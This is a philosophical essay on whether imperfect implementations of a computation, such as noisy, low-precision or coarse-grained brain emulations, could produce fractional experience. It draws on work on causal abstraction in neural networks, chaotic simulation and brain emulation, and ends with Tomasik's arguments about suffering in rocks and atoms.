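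Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that creatures that often entered borderline states might learn to recognise them and name them, perhaps calling them "mizzy". This would require the borderline state to affect what the creature thinks or says. Human perception may include borderline states. Most people can see an image that appears for 200 milliseconds before another image replaces it, but not one that appears for 30 milliseconds. In between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything, and Schwitzgebel thinks that some of these cases may be borderline. The emulations aren't unsure in this way. They would call their headaches mizzy only if errors in their gates happened to produce that report, or if a healthy brain in the same state would also have called its headache mizzy.

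Even when the gates make errors, a changed report wouldn't tell us which of the three readings is correct. If an emulation says its headache is fading, the headache might be milder, or the errors might have changed only what the emulation says. All three readings allow for both possibilities.

It may also be unclear whose report we are hearing. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, imagine 200 robots on a planet that share much of their thinking with a computer in orbit. If they share enough, there is one mind, if they share very little, there are 201, and in between there may be no fact about how many there are. If there is no such fact, then when the computer checks what one of the robots perceives, there is also no fact about whether a single mind is examining itself or one mind is questioning another. If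 the robots reported a headache, we couldn't find out by asking them how many subjects had it, because the answer would come from the same system whose number of minds is in doubt.

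## Attempts to measure how well a system implements a computation

The example of the 1,000 emulations assumed that each had a degree of implementation of 0.3. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on this degree needs a way to measure it that gives the same result whoever does the measuring. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for telling good implementations from bad ones. Most of them wanted to exclude cases like Putnam's rock, but some of their tests might also provide a scale for measuring the degree of implementation.

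### Naturalness

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) proposes a gradient from more to less natural realisations of a computation. In the sentence that Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, Godfrey-Smith applies it only to systems with the right inputs and outputs. A rock that takes no inputs and gives no answers therefore has no place on the gradient for a computation like a person's mind, but any system that behaves correctly does, however strange its internal workings.

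Tomasik considers what might make one realisation more natural than another. A brain can represent a magnitude by how fast a neuron fires, which is itself a magnitude, whereas the digits in a computer stand for different numbers under different conventions. Suppose a circuit turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010. Under the usual convention, it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read the digits from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4, and if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13. Tomasik thinks that a longer program allows fewer of these readings.

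Even if firing rates are more natural than digits, this only ranks them and doesn't measure how natural each one is. Some cases are also hard to rank. The Gray-code counter spreads its right digit over two switches. Another counter might use one switch per digit but count a lever as up at scattered angles and as down at all the angles in between. It isn't clear which counter is less natural.

### Length and cost

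Tyler Millhouse (2019) offers a numerical criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an acceptable mapping minimises the length of the shortest program that can produce a computational description from a physical one. The program is short for the two switches and very long for a rock that supposedly runs a mind. Like the complexities behind Leuenberger's weights, its length is measured in bits and depends on the choice of reference machine.

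The criterion works best when we already know which computation we are asking about. If we use it to find out what a system computes, it favours very simple computations that nobody would associate with pain. Tomasik gives the example of a machine that moves from its first state to its second whatever the input. If we map everything that happens in a brain before noon to the first state and everything afterwards to the second, the brain reliably implements this machine under a very short mapping. Williams separates the question of what it takes to implement a given computation from the question of which computation a system performs. A minimum length could help with the first question, but it is a poor guide to the second.

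Length also does not reflect reliability if the physical description records only one run, because the unreliable switches produce the same record as reliable ones when they complete a cycle without error.

In 2011 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed testing whether access to an object reduces the time or memory needed for a computation. To check the claim that a rock is working out chess moves, we could write a program that chooses moves using measurements of the rock, and compare it with the best program that doesn't use the rock. If both need the same time and memory, the rock contributes nothing to the computation.

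Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this test counts running time, so it gives a different result for Almond's encrypted mind. Trying every key hardly lengthens the program that finds the mind, but it would take vastly longer than running the mind's own program from scratch. Access to the encrypted computer therefore saves nearly all of the running time, but only for someone who has the key. We could give everyone the key, but then we would need a rule about how much help to give, since a long enough hint would make a rock useful too.

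We could try to turn the test into a number by measuring the share of the work that the object saves us. This share can be high for a bad implementation. Suppose a machine meant to factor very large numbers succeeds only once in ten attempts. We can check each answer by multiplying, so we would need about ten attempts, which could still take far less work than factoring the numbers ourselves. The two switches count perfectly but save us almost nothing, because counting to three is already easy. Even a recording can save a lot of work if we only want to reproduce the run it recorded. So the saving measures how useful an object is to us for a particular purpose, which doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that could determine how much pain the object contains.

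### Equally informative states

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini base a stricter test on physical information theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their three conditions:

1. For each value of each variable in the computation, some part of the system must have physical states that map to it.
2. The physical transitions must map to the computational ones.
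3. Each physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

When the warming rock supposedly goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, we can't tell from the machine's state whether a 0 is the first or the second, but we can tell from the rock's temperature. The temperature is more informative than the state, so the rock fails the third condition. Anderson and Piccinini argue that many mappings allowed by other accounts, including accounts with causal conditions, fail in the same way. They can therefore say that some objects don't compute at all, whereas Chalmers holds that everything implements some computation.

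The third condition resembles Mallah's rules about what we may learn from a state, and like them it is a yes-or-no requirement. We could try to measure departures from it in bits. The rock's temperature lets us decide between two possibilities, which is an excess of 1 bit. If the rock alternated for 1,024 steps, it would have 512 zeros, and we could tell from the temperature which one we were at, an excess of 9 bits. But a perfect implementation would score 0 and the excess has no upper limit, so no score would mean half an implementation.

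The test does help with Bostrom's distinction between unreliable gates with a core and those without one. If we could see that a chance device had disconnected a gate's core, we would know that the next output was random, which we couldn't learn from the gate's logical state. Such a gate therefore fails the third condition. A gate without a core has no hidden state of this kind, so it can meet the third condition however unreliable it is, and it violates the second only when it makes an error. This supports Bostrom's claim that the two kinds of gate differ in more than their outputs, but we can't use the test to determine how much experience a perfect run on gates without a core would produce.

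### Swapping a state between two runs

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a procedure for scoring how well a real system implements a computation, which none of these proposals provides. A neural network consists of layers of units, each holding a number that depends on the numbers in the layer before. The researchers want to know which algorithm a trained network has learned, and they can copy, alter and rerun the network as often as they like.

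Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this research with the philosophical debate about implementation. They describe both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*, sets of variables with a rule that determines each variable's value from the values of others. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if a mapping between them preserves the effects of interventions. If we change something in the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same result as when we make the corresponding change in the algorithm and run that:

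τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is the change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in only one. The obvious algorithm takes three steps. If the objects are digits, it sets a variable First to 1 if the first two match and to 0 if they don't, does the same with a variable Second for the last two, and answers 1 if First and Second are equal and 0 if they aren't.

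Suppose we run the algorithm on 1, 1, 0, 1. First is 1, Second is 0, and the answer is 0. On 1, 0, 0, 0, First is 0, Second is 1, and the answer is again 0. If we copy the value of First from the second run into the first run, both variables are 0 and the answer becomes 1. Neither run gives this answer by itself, so copying the value is a good test of whether a network follows the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which one unit holds the first digit minus the second, another holds the second minus the first, and both replace negative numbers with 0. The two units are equal exactly when the digits match. They hold 0 and 0 in our first run, and 1 and 0 in our second. If we copy the 1 and 0 into the first run and then run the later layers, a network that implements the algorithm should change its answer from 0 to 1. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*.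 Researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs, and the network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of swaps after which it gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If 17 swaps out of 20 go as predicted, the score is 0.85.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. In earlier experiments, Geiger and others found no set of units that stood for First in a network that had learned the task. They had to rotate a layer, replacing its units with new variables that mixed them, such as 0.6 of one unit plus 0.8 of another. Swaps of these variables then had the effects expected from the algorithm. Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own region of space would exclude such a mapping, so the network would not count as implementing the algorithm that best explains its behaviour. But if we allow mixtures, we have to decide which ones.

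### A circuit that skips a step

To show why this matters, Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that solves the same task with two inner variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first two digits match. D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes in a single step from all four digits, without separately computing whether the last two match. The output copies D2, and D1 has no effect on anything.

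We can still translate this circuit into the three-step algorithm. First is the value of D1, and Second is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they aren't. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so First is 1 and Second is 0, as they should be. Now we copy in First = 0 from the other run and leave Second unchanged. This sets D1 to 0, so D2 must become 1 to keep Second at 0. The circuit then outputs 1, as the algorithm does.

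Every such swap succeeds, so the circuit scores 1, but only because the translation put the right answer into D2 for the circuit to copy. If we swap D1 without translating, the output never changes. The output then matches the prediction only when the copied value is the same as the one it replaces, which happens half the time if matching and non-matching pairs are equally common. The same circuit therefore scores 1 under one mapping and 0.5 under another. The Gray-code counter has a similar mapping, since its right digit also depends on whether two parts agree.

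Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm if we allow such translations. But they think people who disagree have a sound intuition about explanation, because it would be misleading to explain a child's success by an algorithm related to the child's thinking only in this roundabout way.

### Perfect scores for untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we put no limit on the mapping, almost any network implements any algorithm for the task. They make five assumptions:

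- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption plays the same role as Putnam's premise that an open system never repeats its total state. Because each input produces a distinct state, a flexible enough mapping can recover from that state the values the algorithm's variables should have. The third assumption covers swaps, in which we combine a value from one run with the rest of another. The mapping has to turn each combination into a state of the network, and it can use one that leads to the predicted answer because each output has infinitely many such states,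 more than enough for all the swaps.

Unlike Putnam's mapping, the mapping in this proof covers every input and every swap of values that the network can reach, so the counterfactual condition doesn't exclude it. Geiger and colleagues accept that this is a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn such mappings. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units to do the task with two pairs, and it reached over 99% accuracy. They compared the original units, rotations, and flexible mappings made of small neural networks. For each algorithm, they trained the mappings on 1.28 million swaps and scored them on 10,000 new ones. They then studied Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which two people find something and one of them gives it to the other. The model has to name the person who receives it.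 The algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records the order of the names.

| Network | Algorithm | Score with a rotation | Score with a flexible mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | Compare each pair, then compare the results | Drops substantially in the third layer | Near-perfect in every layer |
| Small network, untrained | The same | Lower, and improves with training | Over 80% in the first layer |
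| Small network, trained | Copy the first object, then work out the answer | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained | Record the order of the names | Close to perfect | Near-perfect |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, untrained | The same | Far from perfect | 100% |

An untrained network has random connections and can't do the task of choosing the right name, so when it scores 100%, that ability must come from the mapping. The smallest Pythia models never learned the task even with full training, yet their untrained versions also scored 100%.

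The third row is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a suitable mapping exists. Finding it may be hard. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible mapping was too small. When they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of those swaps right, which suggests that it had memorised them. Memorisation also mattered for the language models, where the mapping failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

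One response is to allow only rotations, which give low scores to untrained networks and make it harder for the mapping itself to supply the answer. But some networks seem to store information in ways that a rotation can't separate. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences by using the direction of an activity pattern to encode a symbol and the pattern's size to encode the symbol's position. Allowing only rotations would give these networks low scores for an algorithm they may be running. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

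Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the loose definition of implementation and set a stricter standard for good explanations. A useful mapping should help us predict what a system will do with new inputs. For example, if a network has learned to judge whether a price lies between two others, the same mapping should work whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. This may help a computationalist, because whether a system would handle new inputs is a fact about the system. But someone still has to decide which inputs count as new cases of the same task, and Geiger and colleagues admit that we often have only a vague idea of what a task includes. They expect the right limits on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and to depend on what we want to explain. Limits that vary in this way are reasonable for explanations, but they can't reasonably determine how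 much pain a system feels.

### Why a score of 0.85 is not 0.85 of an experience

Suppose researchers agreed on a class of mappings and a set of test inputs, and an emulation of a brain in pain then scored 0.85. If 0.85 of a pain existed, the missing 0.15 would have to correspond to the swaps that failed. But the researchers made those swaps, and without them the emulation might go through exactly the states that the algorithm specifies.

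Different faults can also produce the same score. For example, a computation might have 20 inner variables and so many possible outputs that a swap almost never succeeds by luck. In one emulation, 17 variables always behave correctly when swapped, and the other three, which all deal with vision, never do. In a second, each of the 20 variables behaves correctly 85% of the time. Both emulations score 0.85. On Mallah's view, the first subject might have a full headache and see nothing, while Bostrom could say that the second has less of the whole experience.

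Geiger and colleagues discuss another difficult case, a network that follows an algorithm except on one pair of inputs. Strictly speaking, the network implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception, just as, on Chalmers's account, a system that narrowly fails to implement one automaton fully implements another. They think the simpler algorithm may still be the better description, for example if the larger system treats the odd output as an error and tends to correct it. This is a promising reply to Schweizer, who thinks faults exist only relative to a standard that people choose, because here the system's own behaviour would set the standard. But we could use it only to determine which algorithm to compare the network with, not how much experience is lost when the two differ.

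We would also need to know what a part with no effect on the output would score. On a yes-or-no task it can score 0.5, as in the direct swap of D1, but with 100 equally common answers it might score only 0.01. If the no-effect score is 0.5, a score of 0.85 is 70% of the way from no effect to perfect agreement.

Even if we set these problems aside and treat 0.85 as the chance that each two-valued part of a system behaves correctly, we still have to choose one of the scales considered for Bostrom's unreliable gates. If all 500 subjects on bad hardware have this score, and each has a run without errors, their pains add up to 350 on the scale 2r − 1, where r is the score, and to 195 if we use channel capacity. The first total is higher than the 200 pains on sound hardware, and the second is lower. More swaps wouldn't show which scale is right.

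## Noise, low precision and coarse grain in emulated brains

A score like 0.85 measures how well a system matches an algorithm that is already written down, but nobody has written down the algorithm that a human brain runs. To judge an emulation, we would have to take the target computation from a living brain, which never does quite the same thing twice. An emulation would also round its numbers and leave out much of the brain's chemistry. We need to know which of these differences, if any, would make an emulation implement a mind less well.

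### One extra spike

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. If an animal feels the same touch twice, the same neuron will often produce a different series of spikes. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, asked whether the brain amplifies such small differences. Recording from the part of the cortex that handles whisker touch in living rats, they found that one extra spike in a neuron led to about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, regardless of the stimulus.

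London and colleagues describe this variation as pure noise because it carries no information, but neurons could produce it by following fixed rules. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model network whose output neurons fire according to a rule with no element of chance. Their spikes still look random and come at different times on each trial, even when the network receives no random input. Real neurons can also respond very consistently when experimenters stimulate them directly in a dish, according to *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, which attributes most of the variation in living brains to the activity of the surrounding network.

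The amount of variation also depends on how well experimenters control what the animal is doing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that had learned to touch things with their whiskers. The neurons' responses to touch varied less than they would if spikes came at random at some average rate, and often as little as is mathematically possible. (A neuron that averages 0.3 spikes per touch has to vary, because it can't fire 0.3 of a spike.)

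Irregular firing is therefore weak evidence that brains contain unreliable parts like Bostrom's AND gates. Synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals another by releasing a chemical, are better candidates, because a spike that reaches a synapse often fails to trigger a release.

### Whether ordinary brains would score below one

Suppose a synapse releases neurotransmitter at half of the spikes that reach it, and never without a spike. If the target computation requires release at every spike, the synapse fails half the time. Its channel capacity, one of the scales considered for Bostrom's gates, is then about 0.32. On that scale, a person whose brain depended on such synapses would have about a third as much of every experience as someone with reliable ones.

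If we emulated this person with synapses that released at every spike, the emulation would have three times as much pain as the original, though neither could tell. It seems likely that we have chosen the wrong target. The emulation would pass on twice as many signals as the brain and would probably behave quite differently, so the brain's rule is not "release at every spike". Someone could instead accept the difference in pain and define the amount in an ordinary brain as one unit, but this seems less likely to be right.

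We can instead include the probability of release in the target computation. The rule becomes "when a spike arrives, release with probability 0.5", and a synapse that releases with that probability follows it perfectly. Chalmers allows for probabilistic automata of this kind. An ordinary brain would then score one, and an emulation could fall short by being too reliable or too noisy. Neither a release nor a failure to release would be an error, so we can also deal with ordinary runs, which Bostrom's argument leaves out.

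The same idea solves less when applied to Bostrom's series of computers. Each computer fully implements a program that specifies the error rate of that computer's gates, and even the last one fully implements a program of coin tosses. The degree of implementation therefore never falls, but we still have to say which of these programs produce a headache, as with the near misses in Chalmers's account.

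Defining the target computation as probabilistic helps more in the case of brains. If computationalism is true, the noisy computation that a healthy brain runs is enough for a headache, so that amount of noise can't prevent one. The noise could still reduce the quantity of experience without our noticing, because a fractional headache would feel like a whole one. Our own experience therefore shows that ordinary brains produce some experience, but not that each produces one whole mind on Bostrom's scale.

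Most emulations would only imitate chance. Computers usually do this with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that calculates an irregular series of numbers from a starting value. An emulated synapse might release its chemical whenever the next number was below 0.5. Since the starting value determines the whole series, the release is strictly not a matter of chance. Few computationalists would want a person's experience to depend on whether the chance is real or imitated. They can avoid this by treating the generator's numbers as inputs to a synapse that follows a fixed rule.

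An unreliable gate can be described as a perfect gate plus a source of errors, but this rules out fractional experience only if the two are physically separate. An AND gate that is right 99% of the time behaves like a perfect AND gate with a second signal that reverses its output 1% of the time. On a run without errors, the second signal never reverses anything, so on this description the perfect gate determines every output and the experience is whole. But a gate that tosses a fair coin also behaves like a perfect AND gate with a signal that reverses its output half the time. Without the requirement of physical separation, pure randomisers would therefore produce a whole experience whenever their outputs happened to be correct. A computer with a pseudo-random generator meets the requirement. Bostrom's gates without a core don't, so his argument still applies to them.

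### A chaotic sequence on two computers

Low precision differs from noise because a computer usually rounds a given number the same way every time. Its effects are easiest to see in a simple calculation such as the *logistic map* with its parameter r set to 4, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890 and so on. The calculation is chaotic, so tiny differences, including those from rounding, grow very quickly.

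On average, a difference doubles at each step, so a computer loses one binary digit of accuracy per step. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at about 3.3 steps per decimal digit of precision. An ordinary 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 64-bit number has 53, so accuracy should last about 24 and 53 steps respectively. *Estimating the Largest Lyapunov Exponent Based on Conditional Number* (2017) reports a simulation that lost its accuracy after about 53 steps.

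A 32-bit computer can't store 0.2 exactly, and the nearest number it can store is about 0.20000000298. The table shows the effect of this one error if every later step is exact.

| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.20000000298 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200000 | 0.000000003 |
| 10 | 0.147837 | 0.147839 | 0.000003 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.817 | 0.003 |
| 24 | 0.442 | 0.504 | 0.062 |
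| 28 | 0.648 | 0.004 | 0.644 |

A real 32-bit run also rounds at every step, so its numbers would differ from those in the third column, but it would diverge from a 64-bit run at about the same time.

Scientists who simulate chaotic systems, such as the atmosphere, usually care more about long-run statistics than exact paths. The logistic map produces numbers near 0 and near 1 much more often than near 0.5, in proportions that mathematicians can calculate. A 32-bit computer gets these proportions right only for a while. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) calculated where the map takes each of the roughly one billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1. When they started from an even spread of numbers, the statistics were most accurate after 95 steps, and the long-run error was about 200 times larger than at that point.

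The statistics deteriorate because rounding often sends two numbers to the same one, and paths that have merged never separate. After 100 steps, fewer than a million of the billion numbers are still in use. Every path must eventually repeat. In *When More Data Become Less Informative*, Velichko and Pham (2026) tried 10,000 random starting points in 32-bit arithmetic, and every path had begun repeating by step 7,612. Higher precision delays this but doesn't prevent it. In *Global Orbit Patterns for Dynamical Systems On Finite Sets*, Lozi and Fiol (2009) ran the map from 1,000 random starting points in 64-bit arithmetic. In 596 cases it got stuck at 0, and in the other 404 it entered a cycle of 15,784,521 numbers.

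### The path, the statistics or the single step

If implementing the logistic map meant reproducing its exact path, a 64-bit computer would implement it for only about 30 steps longer than a 32-bit one. The same standard would not work for brains. The cortex amplifies single spikes, so one stray spike could soon make a brain's activity differ from what it would otherwise have been, and nobody thinks that people stop having experiences when this happens.

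Matching a computation's statistics is not enough to implement it. Numbers drawn at random in the right proportions would match the long-run statistics of the logistic map perfectly, although no number would depend on the one before. Similarly, a machine that put an artificial brain into one typical state after another in random order would match the brain's statistics without running its computation.

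It seems better to judge an implementation by how accurate each step is. Chalmers's conditions are about what each state leads to, and a 32-bit computer gets every step of the logistic map right to about seven digits. By this standard it is still a very good implementation after its path and statistics no longer match the exact map's. For a probabilistic target, the equivalent would be to compare the implementation's probability for each possible next state with the target's.

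A path with small errors may also stay close to a true path from a different starting point. *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (Silva, Milani and colleagues, 2016) describes a theorem that a computed path of a logistic map can stay within 10^-8 of a true path for ten million steps. Silva and colleagues dispute this because their simulation exceeded that error in fewer than 100 steps. But if they measured the error against the true path from the same starting point, their result doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the true path to start somewhere slightly different. Nobody has proved such a theorem for a brain, but if something similar held, an emulation with rounding errors would go through almost exactly what the brain would have gone through from a very slightly different state. Its experience would then differ slightly from the brain's, but there would be no reason to call it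 fractional.

Bostrom's argument for fractional experience depends on parts that behave randomly, so it doesn't apply to rounding, which is deterministic. Velichko and Pham ran the logistic map on a small embedded chip and in ordinary software, both in 32-bit arithmetic, and all 1,000,001 stored values agreed exactly. Both machines followed the rounded version of the map without error. If we reduced the precision one digit at a time, each resulting machine would fully implement a slightly different rule.

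Long-run statistics wouldn't be a sensible measure of the degree of implementation either. In Ah-Weng and Coveney's calculations, the eventual error was about 0.016 with 23 binary digits and 0.097 with 24. If the quantity of experience depended on statistical accuracy, an emulation could have more experience with 23 digits than with 24.

An emulated brain is unlikely to get caught in a short cycle, as the logistic map can, because it has far more possible states and receives changing inputs. Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that a large number of states may also explain why weather and climate models work well at low precision. Rounding errors are also tiny compared with the brain's own noise. If a computer stores a voltage of −70 millivolts as a 32-bit number, the rounding error is at most 0.000004 millivolts, which is more than 500,000 times smaller than the variation that London and colleagues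 calculated. With 16-bit numbers, the error is at most about 0.03 millivolts, or about 70 times smaller than that variation.

Rounding can do harm that random noise of the same size wouldn't. Suppose an emulation updates each voltage thousands of times a second, and a neuron should drift upwards from −70 millivolts by 0.02 millivolts at each update. In 16-bit arithmetic, each change is rounded away, so the voltage never moves and the neuron never fires. Something similar could happen to the small changes in synapses by which a brain learns. Faults like these would change how the brain works, and the person might lose particular memories or sensations, but they give us no reason to expect a smaller quantity of an unchanged experience.

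### How much of a brain to include

Anyone who builds an emulation also has to choose its grain. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating whole brains that ranked the possible levels of detail, from models of brain regions, through networks of spiking neurons, down to individual molecules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its main definitions from that roadmap. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as the brain by any means. An *emulation* produces them by implementing the same internal causes and effects "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, might simulate their writing, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

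Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. The table gives simplified versions of four of their scales.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Simple statistical rules | Complex rules, perhaps with some real wiring data | Complete, accurate wiring |
| Changes in connections | None | Short-term only | More extensive | Full, including growth and pruning |
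| Chemical signals that adjust whole circuits | None | One | Several that interact | A complex system with feedback |
| Timing | None, or "before" and "after" | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | Fast enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |

No model scored highly on every dimension, and some features were missing from every model. Fruit flies are among the best cases. Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole adult fly brains, and whole-brain models have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues describe comprehensive emulation of mouse and human brains as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Wiring maps also usually contain little information about the molecules that determine how strongly neurons affect each other.

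These ratings measure detail. Zanichelli and colleagues separately consider *faithfulness*, or how well a model's predictions match the real brain. A simple model could predict a fly's behaviour better than a very detailed one with the wrong settings. Researchers test faithfulness by comparing a model's activity with recordings that they didn't use to build it, or by giving the model a simulated or robotic body and comparing its behaviour with the animal's. But the field has no standard way of scoring the results and lacks complete recordings to compare models with. By September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to see single spikes.

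### A poor copy of a fine mind or a good copy of a coarse one

Suppose an emulation of a human brain in pain gets the wiring and the spikes right but leaves out the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. We could call it a poor implementation of the brain's full computation, which suggests that it might have a fraction of the pain. We could also call it a full implementation of a simpler computation without those signals, which suggests that it has either a whole experience of some kind or none.

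To choose between them, we can ask whether the real brain also implements the simpler computation. The two-bit counter shows that it might not. The right switch moves at every pulse, so it follows a rule of its own even if we ignore the left one. The left switch has no such rule, because whether it moves at a given pulse depends on the position of the right switch. It moves at exactly every second pulse, so it would also be wrong to say that it moves with probability 0.5, though it can look random if we ignore the right switch.

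Two brains might have identical spikes but different levels of some hormone, and therefore go on to fire differently. Rules about spikes alone would then not fully determine which spikes come next, and an emulation that left out chemical signals would run a computation that the brain doesn't run. If chemical signals made no difference to which spikes came next, the brain and the emulation would both fully implement the simpler computation, which involves only spikes.

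Experiments can partly settle this by showing which details researchers need to predict what a brain does next. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the question of which details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the exact timing of spikes matters. In some models, a neuron adds up its inputs too imprecisely for timing to matter, so only its firing rate carries information. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* objects that recordings from living brains show long quiet periods with brief bursts, which suggests that groups of neurons are firing together.

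How noisy we should say a brain is depends on the grain at which we describe it. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have an even chance of firing in a given period. If the target specifies which of them fire, the outcome is as unpredictable as 10,000 coin tosses. If it specifies only the proportion that fire, the outcome is nearly certain to be between 48% and 52%. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* gives a more realistic example, a model network that encodes a stimulus in its spikes. Weak noise moved the spikes noticeably but made almost no difference to how accurately one could reconstruct the stimulus from them. Noise 30 times stronger changed the pattern of spikes a great deal but made the reconstruction only modestly worse. The network is therefore unreliable at the grain of single spikes but fairly reliable at the grain of what it encodes. Anyone who thinks that reliability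 determines the quantity of experience would have to say which grain counts.

Even if we knew which details a brain's activity depends on, we wouldn't know which ones its experience depends on. A target that includes every detail would match only one person's brain at one moment, while a very coarse target would include many other systems. Reducing Suffering asks whether a simulated brain fails to count because it leaves out quantum mechanics, and whether a tiny model of someone's general behaviour counts although it contains no neurons. Tomasik prefers what he calls fuzzy matching, which he explains in another essay there. This approach attributes feelings to a system to the extent that it performs general kinds of operation, such as memory, planning and avoiding harmful things. Many animals and some computer programs would then count to some extent. As with his weights, he regards this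 as a moral choice, so only someone who thinks the amount of pain is a matter of fact has to find the right grain.

A finer emulation is safer for preserving a person's experience. If a brain follows rules at the level of spikes, an accurate emulation of its molecules will follow them too, so it will implement both the fine computation and the coarse one. Implementing both needn't produce two experiences. Bostrom counts a second experience only when a second set of parts can respond independently, and the spikes of an emulated brain can't vary independently of the molecules that produce them.

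Leaving detail out of an emulated brain doesn't guarantee that it will feel less pain. Engineers might remove the chemistry from an emulation and reduce its numerical precision to 16 bits, hoping that it will suffer less. But if pain depends only on which neurons excite which others, the simplified emulation could be in just as much pain as the original.

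## Weakly implemented minds in ordinary matter and their total welfare

Writers who weight experience by simplicity accept that a rock runs the computation of a mind in pain, and say its weight is so small that we can ignore it. But there are so many rocks that, if each contains a tiny amount of pain, the total might exceed the pain of all people and animals. Anyone who wants to reduce suffering would then have to worry mainly about rocks.

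### Simple computations everywhere

Tomasik noticed that his own formula has this problem, because its weights of 2^-K favour very simple computations. They also favour short ones, since even a contrived mapping can be short if it covers only a few steps. According to Reducing Suffering, simple computations occur everywhere in physics, while human minds are exceedingly rare. Tomasik thinks we could give simple computations so little moral value that they don't dominate the total. Alternatively, we could accept that they do.

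In *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics*, published on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik explains why he has come to accept that fundamental physics might contain suffering. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and there are about 10^10 people. If each atom had more than 10^-70 of a person's sentience, the atoms together would have more sentience than humanity.

Tomasik attributes some sentience to atoms because he sees no clear line at which a process becomes too simple to matter. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove, and two protons that come close together also move apart. The reflex is vastly more complex, but both events fit the description "if a certain condition holds, withdraw". Tomasik answers the objection that reflexes are unconscious by arguing that a reflex becomes more conscious as its effects spread through the brain. The repulsion of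 two protons can also affect its surroundings and leave traces that physicists might find later.

This comparison shows only that the two events share an abstract description, as almost any two events do. A computationalist can deny that this description captures what makes pain bad. Scientific theories of consciousness can be misapplied in the same way. One theory links consciousness to recurrent processing, in which signals pass back and forth between brain areas. An electron influences other particles, which influence it in turn, and we could call that recurrent processing too. But the evidence for the theory comes mainly from people's reports of experiences when such processing occurs, and we have no such reports from electrons.

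In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding agrees with Tomasik that we can't definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or fundamental physics, and that common sense is a poor guide here. He still sees reasons to doubt that suffering is so widespread.

### How many extra bits 10^80 atoms can outweigh

The following arithmetic isn't Tomasik's. Suppose a brain runs a computation that produces pain, and another object runs the same computation under a contrived mapping that is d bits longer. The object then has 2^-d times as much pain, so N such objects have more total pain than the brain only if N is greater than 2^d. For various values of N, the table shows how many extra bits the mapping can have before the objects' total pain falls below the brain's.

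| Objects | Number | Extra bits they can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10^10 | 33 |
| Insects | 10^19 | 63 |
| Bacteria | 10^30 | 100 |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 | 266 |

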